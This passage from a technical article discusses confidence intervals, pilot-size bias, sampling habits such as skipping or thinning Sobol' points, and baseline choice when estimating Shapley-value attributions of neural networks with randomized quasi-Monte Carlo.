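| Bootstrap t | 81 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1,698 |

Both bootstrap methods draw new samples from the replicates, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average varies. The percentile method uses the spread of those averages directly, which is too narrow when there are few replicates. The bootstrap t sometimes produced infinitely long intervals, but only with five replicates of a function whose values are all 0 or 1. An auditor who averages yes-or-no answers could have the same problem. All three failures of Student's t also occurred with five replicates, which supports Owen's default of ten.

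L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested functions with at most 32 inputs, fewer than a 7×7 mask with shifts has, and left out rare events. Suppose a model's output changes on only one mask in a thousand. With 640 independent masks, the auditor would miss that change 53% of the time. All the values would then be equal and the interval would have zero width, which can also happen with scrambled points.

If the output has known limits, as a probability does, the auditor can use confidence intervals that are valid at any sample size. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) adapts two recent methods for computing such intervals to RQMC. These methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so their intervals are usually wider. The simplest such interval, from Hoeffding's inequality, is ±0.43 for ten replicates of a probability, however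 closely the replicates agree. The newer methods also use the spread of the replicates, so their intervals can be much narrower when there are many replicates.

### Why a small pilot flatters the method

An interval can be reliable even when the estimated saving is not. The saving has the replicates' variance, S², in its denominator, so an underestimate of the variance inflates the saving more than an equally large overestimate reduces it. With Gaussian errors, this overstates the saving by 29% on average with ten replicates and by 100% with five. Trying several samplers and keeping the one that looks best exaggerates the saving further.

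Outliers can have a much larger effect. Suppose 98% of replicates have an error of 1 unit and 2% have an error of 20. The true variance is about 9, but a pilot of ten replicates contains no outlier 82% of the time. The pilot variance is then about 1, which overstates the saving about ninefold. Student's t still works fairly well, because the average of the replicates usually contains no outlier either.

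L'Ecuyer and colleagues saw this pattern mainly with linear matrix scrambling, the more widely used kind, on smooth functions that were additive or nearly so. Most of the distributions in the study looked nearly Gaussian. Owen explains that nested uniform scrambling has the same variance but is much less prone to extreme outliers, so using it can give a better estimate of the saving. Since neural networks with on/off masks are neither smooth nor nearly additive, an auditor is more likely to overstate a modest saving by chance than to have outliers inflate a large one.

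### Sampling habits that spoil the balance

Several habits that do no harm with independent points can damage low-discrepancy ones. Owen (2020), in *On dropping the first Sobol' point*, studied the effect of skipping the first point and using the next n. This changes the estimate by

(value at the new point − value at the skipped point)/n.

Leaving out the first scrambled point can change an estimate by an amount of order 1/n. For smooth functions, the error with all the points can fall as n^(−3/2), so this change soon becomes larger than the original error. In a test on a sum of exponentials, using 32 to 16,384 points, the error fell as n^(−3/2) with the first point and as 1/n without it. Results for a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing were also clearly worse without the first point.

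If a network's output is between 0 and 1, skipping one of 64 points changes the average by at most 0.016. That hardly matters if the sampling error is 0.05, but it would spoil an estimate with an error of 0.001. Scrambling prevents infinite Gaussian noise, the usual reason for skipping the first point, and keeps the full set of points balanced.

Thinning, or keeping only every k-th point, can do more damage. The first coordinate of a Sobol' sequence alternates between the two halves of the interval, so if a program keeps every second point, the first patch of an image is either visible in every mask or hidden in every mask. The replicate then can't measure that patch's effect, however many runs it contains. This can happen when two processors take alternate points and one crashes. It is safer to give each processor a consecutive block whose size is a power of two. Runs that time out should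 be repeated instead of dropped.

Round decimal sample sizes also cause trouble. If 1,024 on/off masks balance a pair of patches exactly, stopping at 1,000 leaves out 24. An interaction with coefficient a can then add an error of up to 0.024a, compared with a typical error of 0.032a for independent masks. Leaving out 2% of the runs can therefore remove most of the benefit for that pair. An auditor with 1,000 runs could instead use 15 replicates of 64 points, 960 in total. Halton points are an alternative because they have few especially good sample sizes, so round numbers hardly harm them.

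### Other ways to spend the same runs

Pairing and regression are the main alternatives to low-discrepancy sampling. A regression that explains a share p of the variance also reduces the number of runs needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p). Fitting it uses up some of the data, so with 1,000 runs and 200 coefficients, the remaining error is about as large as if only 800 runs were available. But a regression can include the few large interactions, whereas a low-discrepancy design has to balance all groups of a given size to be sure of covering them.

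As with Shapley values, these gains overlap with those from low-discrepancy points. Owen finds the same for control variates, which are simpler functions whose exact averages are known. Subtracting one from the integrand helps MC, but RQMC often averages the simpler function so accurately that subtracting it adds little. The choice of regression may matter more if the model's outputs are random, since Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP helped most when outputs were noisy and when there were many features relative to runs.

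Using coarser features is a more certain way to reduce the number of model runs. One Shapley ordering takes 257 runs for an image with 256 tiles, but 65 if the auditor merges the tiles into 64 larger ones. With 10,000 runs, the auditor can then evaluate 153 orderings instead of 38. The auditor can no longer score the original tiles separately, but many audits don't need to distinguish neighbouring tiles.

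With ten groups of features, 1,024 runs cover every coalition, so the Shapley values have no sampling error. An auditor should therefore ask whether ten or twelve meaningful groups would do before adopting a better sampler for hundreds of small features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) points out that an ordinary bootstrap can still report some uncertainty when every coalition has been run, because it treats the coalitions as a random sample from an unlimited supply. The paper proposes a bootstrap that accounts for the finite number of coalitions.

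### Precise scores for a poor question

More runs, or better placed ones, bring an estimate closer to the exact score, but that score depends on the baseline, the value the auditor substitutes for a hidden feature. For the model f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, a baseline of 0 for both features gives each a Shapley value of 1/2. A baseline of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second gives them values of 0 and 1, respectively. Four runs are enough to compute either pair of values exactly, but no sampling method can show which baseline to use.

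Musco and Witter list fixed baselines and baselines drawn at random from data among the options, and their accuracy guarantee applies once the auditor has chosen one. Aanes similarly notes that running every coalition eliminates sampling variance only for the chosen way of computing the output with features missing. One common choice ignores the dependence between features and another accounts for it, and the two give different Shapley values.

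The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose an unsuitable baseline shifts a score by 0.05 and the typical sampling error is 0.02. The root mean squared error is then 0.054. Cutting the variance fivefold lowers it only to 0.051, but shrinks the confidence interval by more than half. Because the interval covers only sampling error, the estimate looks much more reliable when it is hardly more accurate.

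An auditor can get some idea of the bias by repeating the calculation with a second reasonable baseline and seeing how far the two scores differ. Splitting 2,000 runs between the two baselines raises the typical Monte Carlo error of each score by 41%. Using the same masks for both baselines makes the estimated difference more precise, as long as the two outputs tend to rise and fall together.
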